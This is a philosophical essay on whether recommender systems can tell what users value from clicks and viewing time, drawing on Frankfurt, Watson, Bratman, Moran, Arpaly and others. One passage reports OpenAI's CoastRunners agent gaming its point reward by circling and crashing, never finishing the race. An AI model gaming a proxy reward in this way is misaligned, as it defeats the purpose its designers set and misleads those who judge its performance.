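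In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis holds that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, an account that does not appeal to a judgement that the thing is good. An addict may desire a drugged daze but not value it, because they do not want to want it. Lewis then defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. What a person values today can therefore differ from what is a value. For example, someone might want to love constant online argument, but lose that wish when they picture such a life in detail.

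Michael Bratman holds that a person endorses a desire when they have a standing policy of giving it weight as a reason in their deliberation, and that policy does not conflict with their other policies. Someone might have a policy of giving no weight to the urge to check their phone at dinner. They still feel the urge and sometimes act on it, but they do not count it as a reason. Such policies can shape a person's conduct for months or years, which makes them a more plausible guide to what the person stands for than a passing wish.

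A researcher following Frankfurt or Lewis would ask someone who watches celebrity gossip every night whether they want to have the desire to watch it. One following Watson would ask whether they think it is worth their time, and one following Bratman would ask how much weight they give that desire when planning an evening. The answers can differ, because a person may think gossip worthless and still be quite happy to be someone who enjoys it.

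Behaviour is still relevant on this view, because Watson holds that to value something is partly to want it. If an alleged value never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence that they don't hold it. Someone who professes to value documentaries, but has plenty of free evenings and has never felt any desire to watch one, is probably mistaken about themselves. A log of behaviour can therefore cast doubt on some sincere claims about values, even if it cannot establish what the person does value.

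### Second-order desires and the feed

*Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) describes a user who keeps falling for clickbait about faded celebrities and political outrage. This user may have a higher-order preference not to be drawn to such content, because they care about being productive, reading accurate news and spending less time on screens. The paper calls clicks, likes, ratings and viewing times "at best coarse-grained proxies" for what people care about.

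Another of their cases is harder for a recommender to handle. A woman is depressed after a divorce, and her friend reads everything she posts. The friend cares about her but reads for the drama, and dislikes doing so, wishing to focus instead on what she needs. The feed shows the friend posts that they endorse reading, but it encourages a motive that they reject. A ranking of posts cannot capture this problem, because the same post would come first under either motive.

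Schuster and Lazar, however, rest only part of their criticism on what users endorse. Their main standard is whether people attend to what they morally ought to, and someone who wholeheartedly approved of ignoring a depressed friend would still fail it.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, make a similar criticism in terms of considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. They note that many users deplore the moral outrage in online debate yet engage with posts that provoke it. They add that some commitments, such as wanting a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation, correspond to no action a recommender could observe. Considered preferences are not quite the same as endorsement, though, because people may not now approve of what they would choose under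 better conditions. Johanna Thoma raised this difficulty for "latent" preferences.

Brown makes a stronger claim, that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. People are true to themselves, in one important respect, when they act on desires they endorse.
2. Recommenders choose what to show mainly on the basis of behavioural signals such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.
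3. Nobody can infer a person's second-order desires from those signals.
4. Recommenders therefore cannot track their users' second-order desires.
5. A system that influences what people do without tracking what they endorse leads them to act on desires they do not endorse.
6. Recommenders therefore work against their users' second-order desires by design.

Premise 1 comes from Frankfurt. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. But people often have no second-order desire about what they watch. If a user does not care whether they are the sort of person who likes cat videos, watching one cannot conflict with a second-order desire, and Frankfurt would call them wanton about it. Brown also accepts that people form some second-order desires only when a question prompts them. The lawyer may begin to want another life when a colleague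 asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Before that conversation, nobody could have frustrated the desire or inferred it. The argument therefore applies only to viewing about which a person has some higher-order attitude.

Premise 2 is broadly true, though some platforms add survey results to their formulas, as Lazar and colleagues note. X also lowers an item's score based on the predicted chance that a user will tap "not interested" or block the author. Those taps are behaviour too, but they show the user's judgement of the item more directly than a pause does.

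Brown gives two versions of premise 3. In one place the signals "poorly correlate" with second-order desires, and in another the desires "cannot be inferred" from behavioural data at all. For behaviour to carry no information about endorsement, every possible log would have to be exactly as probable for users who endorse what they watch as for users who do not:

P(log | user endorses) = P(log | user does not endorse)

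The twelve-second video does not establish this, because it shows only that a single pause is compatible with six states of mind. It does not show that all six are equally likely to produce a pause, let alone that they would produce the same log over a year.

Brown's own evidence also counts against the stronger version. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) let people set screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Brown reasonably takes these results as evidence that people use social media against their second-order desires, but the results are themselves behavioural data. People also block accounts, mute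 words, or delete an app and later reinstall it, often to control what they will want or do later. These acts bear on second-order desires much more directly than pauses do.

Even when a user sets a limit on their viewing time, it can be unclear what they reject. Patricia Greenspan, discussing Frankfurt, observes that a smoker may reject the ill effects of the habit without rejecting the desire to smoke. Similarly, a user who sets a one-hour limit may love the videos and object only to the lost sleep. The limit is evidence that they want to watch less, but not that they would disown any particular video. The absence of limits and blocks does not show approval either, because many users see no point in the controls and never use them.

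The weaker version of premise 3, that ordinary signals carry too little information, is much easier to defend. Collecting more of the same signals may not help. In the earlier invented example, a fifth of users valued a certain kind of video, and they were 1.2 times as likely as the rest to pause on it. The pauses are not independent, because someone drawn to bright colours will stop every time whether or not they value what they see. If they were independent, ten pauses would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability that a user values such videos from 20 per cent to about 61. As it is, the tenth pause adds little to the first. Engineers would learn more by checking for a different kind of act, such as searching for these videos.

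Brown does not state step 5, but the conclusion needs something like it. As written, the step is too strong, because a system that fails to track a desire does not necessarily work against it. A feed in random order tracks nobody's second-order desires but would still satisfy some of them by luck. To reach the conclusion, Brown needs a premise that what people engage with differs from what they endorse in a consistent direction, for instance because tempting items attract more clicks than worthwhile ones.

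Schuster and Lazar suggest how this could happen. Platforms earn money from engagement and train their systems to increase it, and a system trained on a proxy can exploit the gap between the proxy and the real aim. They give the example of a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer in circles and crash into objects that earned points. It outscored most human players but never finished the race. Clicks could be a similarly poor proxy for what users endorse, but how poor is an empirical question. If people mostly endorse what they click on, a system with no information about endorsement would still show them things they endorse most of the time.

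The weakened premises support a narrower conclusion, that a recommender optimised for engagement will frustrate second-order desires wherever the two diverge, and that its engineers will often be unable to detect this from clicks and pauses. This is still a serious fault of design, in the sense that it can occur without anyone intending it. But because behaviour carries some information about what people endorse, platforms can do more than ask them. They can also give more weight to what people do to try to control their own use.

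### Values as criteria for choosing

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that adding second-order desires to the model, as preferences about preferences, still leaves rankings that mix values with addictions, fashions and social pressure. To decide which preferences to trust, an analyst needs some idea, from outside the rankings, of what counts as full information or an undistorted choice.

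In a related argument, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of the meaning of values, and that a single scale of utility cannot represent values that people cannot measure against each other. For example, a woman who cannot rank an evening with her father against an evening finishing her novel need not be indifferent between them. If she valued the two exactly equally, a small payment to stay at home and write would settle the matter, but it would not settle it when she cannot rank them.

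Edelman and colleagues favour what they call thick models of value, which include some account of what values are and how they relate. In one such model, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues represent values as the criteria a person weighs when making a meaningful choice, excluding those that are only a means to something else. One parent choosing a cooking video may look for a technique to master, while another looks for something the children can join in with. If they pick the same video, their logs match, but the first might next want a harder recipe and the second a craft project. A system that represented each parent's criterion could make sensible suggestions outside cooking too.

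To find these criteria, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. When asked what they were paying attention to, they mentioned whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

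That figure measures whether people accepted the procedure, not whether the criteria they named are the ones they use when choosing. An interviewer may also supply a value that the participant merely agrees to. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long exchanges with an AI system it becomes hard to separate what users would have reported unprompted from suggestions they accept, and the warning applies to these interviews as well. People can also attend to a criterion without endorsing it. Someone may always notice how popular a video is, care about popularity for its own sake, and wish they did not. This person's own reflection would exclude popularity from their values, so the proposal still depends on endorsement. The proposal improves on a bare second-order desire by recording what the person sees in the things they choose.

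### Why reflection should have the last word

Watson objects that a person can be a wanton about their second-order desires too. A second-order desire is just another desire, so it only adds one more to the conflict. A user who wants to scroll, and also wants not to want to, may have picked up the second desire from a magazine and not care whether it wins. If a third-order desire is supposed to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

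Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the ordering of desires, makes a desire the person's own. In his view, people mostly commit themselves to courses of action. They ask what is most worth doing, and the wish to be moved by the corresponding desire follows from the answer.

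Frankfurt later proposed that endorsement requires being satisfied with a higher-order desire, meaning that one has no inclination to change it. Being satisfied is not a further desire, so the series of higher-order desires can stop. But a person may have no such inclination because they are resigned or exhausted, and Frankfurt had to add that the satisfaction must come from understanding and assessing one's own condition. This requirement seems to bring back the kind of evaluation Watson started from. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) argues that Frankfurt's theory also contradicts some of his earlier insights.

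Watson answers the regress by arguing that people can reject one of their values only from the standpoint of others, so someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint left. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that this only moves the regress from desires to supposedly rational values, unless Watson can give reasons to think those values rational. Piper is right if the aim is to show that a person's values are correct. But we can find out what someone values without showing that, because a badly grounded value can still be theirs.

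Piper also questions why judgement should represent the person better than desire does. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of the same book, argues that whichever motive causes an action expresses the self at that moment. On this view, a user who scrolls until two in the morning is expressing themselves, whatever they think of it the next morning. Bratman's account offers the best reply, since it gives authority to policies because they organise a person's life over time, which the urge to see one more clip does not do, and not because they are of a higher order. But a lasting habit of care can also organise a person's life, even if the person disapproves of it, and critics of the endorsement view point to characters such as Huckleberry Finn, whose conduct is better than his principles.

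Endorsement may also come from conditioning or social pressure. Watson discusses people whose upbringing has left them averse to divorce although they see no justification for staying married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but he denies that the aversion is one of their values, because it does not depend on their judgement. Similarly, a viewer may feel guilty about watching romance serials because friends sneer at the shows. If a platform treated all such guilt as a second-order desire and hid the serials, it would be enforcing the friends' taste.

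Watson's test works when a person's judgement conflicts with their upbringing, but it cannot detect an upbringing that has also shaped the judgement. Frankfurt accepts the consequences. He holds that if someone deliberately makes another person a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. By the same reasoning, if a platform taught a user to love scrolling and to approve of loving it, the user's desires would agree with each other and Brown's complaint would no longer apply. It would be odd if a platform could answer the complaint by shaping the user's approval as well as the desire.

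A defender of the endorsement view could plausibly add that the person must still endorse the desire after learning how they came to have it. Influence alone cannot disqualify an endorsement, because everyone learns their standards from somewhere. Someone who learns that they like cooking videos because their grandmother cooked with them will probably still approve of the taste, but they may not approve of despising their neighbours once they learn that they do so because angry posts kept them on an app. Their viewing history cannot show whether they would still endorse a desire after learning its origin, so a researcher would have to explain the origin and ask them again.

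## The view that values must be ones a person can claim as their own

People can attribute a desire to themselves without approving of it. A jealous man may admit that the jealousy is his and be ashamed of it. People can also approve of a desire they don't have. Someone may wish they wanted to read poetry without ever feeling drawn to a poem. On David Lewis's account, this person values poetry because they desire to desire it. Other philosophers also require self-ascription, meaning that the person can attribute the value to themselves under a description they accept. On their view, this person would like to value poetry but doesn't yet.

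How a value is described matters because the same behaviour fits many descriptions. Suppose a woman watches a Welsh-language crime serial every evening to keep up the language her grandmother spoke. A recommender might accurately class her viewing as subtitled crime drama. But if asked whether she values subtitled crime drama, she would probably say no. She could claim the value as her own only if its description mentioned the language.

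### Identity, avowal and life stories

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard connects reasons and values with what she calls practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have a jumble of these, such as parent, Catholic, nurse or somebody's friend. Korsgaard argues that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by considering whether someone with their identity could act on it as a matter of principle. A psychiatrist who feels like gossiping about a patient sees that psychiatrists don't do that. Someone who violates a deep enough identity can no longer think of themselves in the way that made their life worth living, which is why people say they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing.

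A practical identity is different from a true description of oneself. Someone may be left-handed and live within a mile of a canal without seeing either fact as a reason to act. Most of the facts a recommender could reveal to people about themselves are of this kind. A user may be grouped with people who watch pressure-washing videos after eleven at night, but probably doesn't value themselves as a member of that group. The woman who watches the serial, however, may well value herself as a Welsh speaker.

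Korsgaard rejects Frankfurt's claim that adults can be wantons. She argues that a reflective being who follows the desire of the moment treats that desire as a reason, and so commits herself to a principle, even if a poor one. This would imply that someone scrolling idly has endorsed scrolling, which is hard to believe of a person who picked up the phone without noticing. Her argument is more plausible for people who are actually reflecting.

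Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains how people can know their own attitudes in a way that no observer can. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you answer by looking at the sky and deciding whether it will, not by examining your past behaviour. Moran calls this avowing the belief, and contrasts it with attributing an attitude to yourself on the evidence, as an observer might. He describes a patient whose analyst gives her convincing evidence that she feels betrayed, but who does not see what happened as a betrayal when she thinks about it. She can report the feeling but not avow it, so she remains estranged from it.

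A viewing history could put a user in the patient's position. A man who learns that he watches four hours of videos about luxury watches each week may conclude that he must care about watches. But if he considers the watches themselves and finds nothing in them to care about, he has inferred a value from his behaviour without endorsing it. Moran also discusses Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop gambling and wonders whether he will. His record may support a prediction that he will relapse, but if he relies on the prediction, he avoids a decision that only he can make. Likewise, a forecast of what the user will watch next week doesn't settle whether he should go on watching.

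Avowal is better suited to beliefs, intentions and values, which people make up their minds about, than to states such as being thirsty or finding a tune catchy. People don't decide to be in those states, and evidence can sometimes correct what they think about them.

Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people become persons by understanding their lives as an unfolding story, and that an action or trait belongs to someone to the extent that it has a place in that story. Most of the story is implicit, but it must meet two constraints. The articulation constraint requires that people can explain parts of it, such as why they changed jobs, when someone reasonably asks. The reality constraint requires that the story fit the basic facts, so a living man who claims to have commanded the French at Waterloo violates it. Schechtman allows that traits people cannot articulate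 are still theirs, though to a lesser degree.

The reality constraint gives behavioural data a role even on this view. Someone who sees themselves as a keen follower of the news can't easily keep that part of their story if they have not read, watched or heard any news for two years. A single platform's log could not establish that they had gone without news, since they may read a newspaper.

### Whose description the log uses

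Greene and Shmueli (2020) apply narrative theories of identity to recommenders, drawing mainly on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur and the psychologist Jerome Bruner. On these theories, an event gets its meaning from its place in a story that someone tells afterwards. But logs contain only the kinds of event that engineers decided in advance to record. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Paul Dourish, who points out that someone clicking "Buy now" cares about the book that will arrive in a day or two, not the updated database record.

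Greene and Shmueli find the same problem in a Facebook system that uses reinforcement learning to decide whether to send a user a notification. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Facebook's system receives rewards for the user's activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification it sends. Engineers choose the possible actions, the rewards, the limits on what the system may do and the features that describe the user. Greene and Shmueli argue that few if any of these choices capture how the user would interpret the situation. For example, someone who opens the app to check on a sick friend may earn the system the same reward as someone who opens it out of boredom.

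Greene and Shmueli also suspect that many regularities in the data come from a platform's design more than from its users' preferences. If an app's only button is a heart, people will press it to agree, to sympathise or to show that they have seen a message, and a model will find a strong pattern of "liking". They conclude that there is no single best way to encode behaviour. Even if they are right, an encoding that separates sympathy from approval would be better for most purposes than one that combines them.

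Greene and Shmueli propose that personalization should aim at "narrative accuracy", the subjective fit between a person's self-narrative and both the data that go into a recommender and the recommendations that come out. For the Welsh speaker, the label "subtitled crime drama" fits poorly as input, and a feed full of Danish crime dramas would fit poorly as output. Greene and Shmueli suggest that platforms ask users about important events, in the form "You did XYZ, but did you mean ABC?", so that users can choose how their behaviour is described. They also discuss legal rights to correct personal data.

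Their 2019 paper includes a similar "right reasons" criterion, which requires a personalized decision to capture the person's goals, attitudes and motives in the context. A Welsh serial recommended only because it contains a murder would fail this test, even if the woman enjoyed it. Greene and Shmueli also consider a recommendation less personal, other things being equal, if it is based on the behaviour of people who do not share the user's social and moral identity. Engineers usually choose a user's "nearest neighbours" to reduce prediction error, so these neighbours may not share the user's identity.

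Luciano Floridi, by contrast, writes that "You are your information", so whatever someone does to your data they do to you. Greene and Shmueli object that this would make identity theft literal kidnapping, and that it exaggerates the importance of how others classify us, because people can reject a label. But a label can be true even if the person rejects it. The man who watched four hours of watch videos may be right that he doesn't value watches, but he would be wrong to deny that he watched the videos.

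Greene and Shmueli acknowledge that platforms might predict behaviour less well if they pursued narrative accuracy, particularly nonconscious behaviour, which on the authors' Kantian reasoning should not represent a person's moral identity anyway. They do not offer a way to measure narrative accuracy. A survey could ask users how well a profile fits them, but people might rate the most flattering profile highest.

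### Whether ignoring users' accounts wrongs them

Greene and Shmueli also argue that platforms can wrong users by ignoring what they say about themselves. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when police officers disbelieve a witness because he is black. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of an experience, as with sexual harassment before it had a name.

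According to Greene and Shmueli, a platform may commit testimonial injustice if it lets users mark recommendations as bad but ignores the marks, or if it uses nonconscious behaviour and gives no weight to explicit feedback. It may commit hermeneutical injustice if its categories cannot represent what users meant to do.

Greene and Shmueli admit taking "interpretive liberties" with Fricker's ideas. Her central cases of testimonial injustice involve prejudice about a social identity such as race or sex. A company may ignore a dislike button without any such prejudice, because dislikes predict viewing poorly or because viewing earns more money. But it may have a more general bias. Brown quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver's observation that recommenders treat behavioural signals "as more truthful than users' explicit ratings". Engineers who assume this without checking are discounting people's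 word for no good reason. The complaint is weaker if they have checked, although a dislike button with no effect would still be deceptive.

The charge of hermeneutical injustice applies less well. In Fricker's example, the women lacked a concept for their experience. Someone who hate-watches a video has a word for it, but the platform has nowhere to record it. A closer parallel would be a user who came to understand themselves only through the platform's categories. Greene and Shmueli warn of something like this, that platforms' "thin" versions of people may begin to replace people's own "thick" identities.

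### Predicting one person's aims from other people's

In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition* (2019), the philosopher Owen King objects to recommender systems inferring what someone wants from what similar people want. He calls attributing an aim to a person presumptuous if the main evidence is that most people who share some characteristic with them have that aim.

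King imagines a student, Celina, who will get one of three campus jobs: selling university merchandise at events, monitoring car parks or doing clerical work for philosophers. In one version, she is travelling, so her parents choose for her. They pick the sales job because they know she thrives on new experiences and dislikes having to be assertive. In another, an administrator picks the same job because he believes most women are not assertive enough for the car park and is sure that a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention at events. Celina would have chosen the sales job herself, so both decisions are correct, but the administrator's is presumptuous.

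King then changes the story so that Celina has become more assertive on her travels and would prefer the car park. Her parents and the administrator are now equally wrong. But her parents have made an understandable mistake about Celina, whereas the administrator never considered her as an individual.

Presumptuous reasoning can be reliable. In another of King's examples, Sara has bought a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. A system might predict that she will visit an outdoor pool because most people of her age and income who bought these things planned to. Someone else could reach the same conclusion by asking what she would use each item for. King concedes that the statistical prediction may deserve more confidence. But only the second approach makes sense of Sara as a person with purposes and produces an explanation that she could give for her own visit,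 since what similar shoppers do is not her reason for swimming.

Collaborative filtering is, by design, presumptuous in King's sense. King's definition still seems to apply to newer models such as X's. These may seem less presumptuous because they process the user's own sequence of actions, but they have learned from other users what usually follows a given sequence.

King also explains why platforms may not notice some of their mistakes. Someone with a vague wish to be outdoors will happily accept an invitation to go water-skiing, although a hike would have pleased them just as much. A system that had attributed to them a specific desire to water-ski would count the acceptance as a success. King says there is "no error signal", and because people tend to stick with specific plans, the person may come to have the desire the system attributed to them. If the suggestion was based on the habits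 of similar people, the person also becomes a little more like them. King presents this as a possible mechanism and does not measure how common it is.

A value can still be someone's own if a presumptuous recommendation introduced them to it. The Welsh speaker might discover a choir through a recommendation based on strangers' viewing histories, join it, and come to care about it deeply. She could then claim the value under her own description. The earlier prediction that she would like the choir was correct, but it expressed nothing about her values at the time.

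### Deferring to an algorithm about one's own mind

People can also apply this kind of reasoning to themselves. Casey Doyle (2024), in *Listening to algorithms*, argues that it is out of place for people to hand over inquiry into their own minds to AI. One of his examples, which Brown discusses, is Amazon's Halo band, a wearable device that estimated people's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be strange to tell a friend, "I'm angry, my band has informed me so."

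Doyle compares this to the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law, where critics object to "guilt by membership in a reference class". In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to generalizations about groups they belong to. Doyle explains this entitlement with agentialism, a view close to Moran's, on which people have authority about their own minds because what they believe, desire and intend is up to them. On this view, people who defer to an algorithm give up the job of making up their own minds.

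The argument is more convincing for values than for anger. People don't usually decide to be angry, and someone who is shouting may realise they are angry only after others have noticed. But a person who asks "Do I value this?" has to consider whether the thing is worth caring about, and a device that reports what similar people care about can't do that for them.

Brown defends some reliance on recommendations. In one of his cases, Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties, notices how much LGBTQ+ content appears in his feed and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Brown also cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown argues that the recommendations led Hao and House to ask questions,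 which they answered for themselves rather than deferring to an algorithm.

Doyle can accept this, because he restricts his argument to "pure deference", in which people trust an algorithm's output without weighing it against their other evidence. Brown disagrees with him more directly about reasoning from similar people. Brown cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks someone deciding whether to have a child can rationally look at how parenthood has gone for people like them. But that person is predicting what an experience would be like, which is different from settling what they value now. House's case involves both kinds of question, since she could discover an attraction partly from outside evidence, but it was up to her to decide what place to give it in her life.

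Brown is more worried that users will misunderstand why they are shown particular content. In one example, Farah, a Muslim woman from a conservative family, considers herself progressive. Her feed contains a lot of content for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must behave like one and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the platform may be showing her this content mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, an area of London with many Muslim residents. If so, she has revised her story about herself because of her address. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show what "users like you" means, including whether those users are similar in behaviour or location.

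### When people invent their reasons

Asking people whether they claim a value as their own is a less useful test if they are often wrong about why they act. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why anyone would behave that way, much as an onlooker would.

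Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further by getting people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed at once in only about 13 per cent of these trials and, counting later reports, detected at most about a quarter of the switches. Some explained their choice by features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Explanations given for the swapped photographs were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

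Later experiments found the effect for moral and political opinions too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported that false feedback about people's political answers could shift their attitudes, and that some of the change remained a week later. The shift was larger if participants had explained the false answer.

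But people can do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this guidance, they detected 80 per cent of the switches.

The experiments with stockings and faces concern the causes of particular choices, and people can be wrong about why they made a choice but right about what they value. A shopper who says she chose the stockings for their quality may value quality even though position determined her choice. Moran's account allows for this, because people avow a value by considering what is worth caring about, not by investigating what caused their choices. But whether logged behaviour expresses a value depends on what caused the behaviour. If the Welsh speaker values the language but keeps watching only because each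 episode ends on a cliffhanger, her viewing does not express that value.

The moral survey is a harder case because the participants were stating their views, not explaining an earlier choice. Some may have had no settled opinion, and others may have deferred to what they took to be their own written answer, much as Doyle's imagined user defers to the band. A sincere statement of a value is weaker evidence when someone else supplied the wording.

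In an earlier paper, *There's Something About Authority*, Doyle argues that we should presume people are right about their current conscious states unless we can explain what led them into error. The researchers could give such an explanation for the reversed answers because they had altered them. A platform that points only to the general fallibility of self-reports has not explained how a particular user went wrong. Barz, in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, doubts that Doyle's rule gives a correct and philosophically significant account of people's authority about themselves. The rule may still be sensible for platforms, but it would not protect people's explanations of past choices, because those are not current conscious states.

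*Better than they know themselves?* argues instead that limited self-understanding is an essential part of being a subject, so an algorithm that bypassed those limits would not really know the person. Even if this is right, we would still need a way to tell whether someone's account of their own behaviour is true.

Schechtman's reality constraint, which requires a person's story to fit the facts, only partly helps with this. It rules out the claim "I chose her for her earrings" when the speaker chose the other woman, and an accurate log could expose the error. But the shopper who praises the stockings' quality tells a coherent story that fits every fact she can easily check. Nisbett and Wilson could challenge it only because they had used identical pairs and could compare many shoppers. Discovering the relevant facts may therefore take an experiment. Platforms can experiment by changing the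 order of items, but these experiments usually measure average effects and don't establish why a particular person watched a particular video.

The articulation constraint does not solve the problem either, since participants readily gave reasons for choices they had never made. Users asked Greene and Shmueli's proposed question, "You did XYZ, but did you mean ABC?", might accept ABC just as participants accepted the wrong photograph, and might even come to believe it after explaining it. It would be safer to ask users what they were doing before suggesting an answer.

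## The view that conduct shows what people value, endorsed or not

Some people act better than their principles, and it would be strange to look for their values only in those principles. Philosophers often cite Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's 1884 novel. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and resolves to do what he thinks is right. But when the opportunity comes, he can't go through with it. He scolds himself for his weakness and decides that since being good is so hard, he may as well stay bad.

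If values are what a person endorses, Huck values the property rights of Jim's owner and does not value Jim's freedom, because he has thought about the matter as carefully as he can and sided with the law. Many readers find it hard to accept that these are his values, and several philosophers have developed theories in which Huck's conduct shows what he cares about more accurately than his conclusions do.

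### Acting for a reason without recognising it

In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly argues that Huckleberry Finn deserves praise because he acts for the reason that makes his action right, even though he does not know that this reason makes it right. By contrast, a person can do the right thing for an irrelevant reason. Kant's grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads a great novel, *Lolita*, only for the scandal.

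Whether Huck is like the grocer depends on what moves him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck is a racist boy who does something good by accident, merely because he is soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly thinks that weeks of talking to Jim have led Huck to see him as a person much like himself, without ever deliberating about it. At one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which would make no sense in his society if Jim were less than a person. Twain later described the novel as a collision between "a sound heart and a deformed conscience", which fits either reading.

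A defender of the endorsement view could agree that Huck acts well but deny that he values Jim's freedom. Arpaly writes about concern, which she takes to be a form of desire, rather than about values. But if a value is something a person treats as a reason for acting, Huck seems to qualify, since he treats Jim's being a person as a reason whenever he protects him. The dispute is then over whether someone can treat a thing as a reason without thinking of it as one. Arpaly thinks this is perfectly possible. She describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates, and whom most people would call a kind person who is bad at abstract thought.

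An impulse can defeat a principle without revealing a deep concern. Arpaly contrasts Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He blamed them on fatigue and overcame them fairly easily. Suppose one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if his reason were the same as Huck's, his compassion would be shallow, because it took exhaustion to bring it out. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome a sincere conviction without the help of exhaustion.

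Arpaly offers three rough signs of how much someone cares about something. Caring affects their emotions, so a person who cares about morality feels guilt at the thought of doing wrong and anger at news of an atrocity. It also affects what they notice, as when a bird-lover notices a bird on the roof. And the more they care, the more it takes to stop them from acting. The strength of a feeling at one moment is a poor guide to how much someone cares, since a thirsty person may feel their desire for a soda more intensely than their concern for their friends.

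### What people notice, care about and are disposed to do

Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She had not chosen to forget, but she was mortified and felt she owed an apology. Smith argues that what people notice, neglect and feel normally reflects their evaluative judgments, meaning their tendencies to regard things as important, whether or not they put these into words. A friend whose birthday is forgotten can therefore reasonably take this as a sign of how much they matter to the person who forgot. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2006), Smith defends philosophers who deny that people are responsible only for what they choose or control.

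The way people ordinarily assign blame gives Smith's account some support. Trakas observes in *Mnemonic agency?* that people commonly blame someone who forgets their mother's birthday, although nobody forgets on purpose. Trakas also describes a manager who, when deciding whom to promote, forgets the default male candidate's mistakes and the accomplishments of women and minority employees. On Smith's account, such lapses could reveal whom the manager takes seriously, even if the manager sincerely believes in equal treatment. But a lapse reveals much less when it has another cause, such as illness or a week without sleep.

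Smith's account does not treat everything that holds a person's attention as evidence of a moral value. The essay *We are complex beings; no one is all good or all bad*, which draws on her work, points out that someone who lingers over the thought of a chocolate soda but not a strawberry one prefers chocolate, and that this reveals nothing about their moral preferences or values. Much of the viewing time that platforms record is this kind of lingering.

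Chandra Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, also locates the self outside reflective judgement. He considers a man with a puritanical upbringing who judges, even when calm and sober, that sex is sinful. Gary Watson's test of what someone would say in a cool moment would count this judgement among the man's values, but Sripada thinks it reflects only the man's upbringing. For Sripada, a person's "deep self" consists of what they care about. For example, Katya, a student, wants to catch a bus to get to a chemistry class. She needs the class for a medical degree, which she wants because she cares about relieving suffering. Her other desires depend on that care, which does not depend on any further aim.

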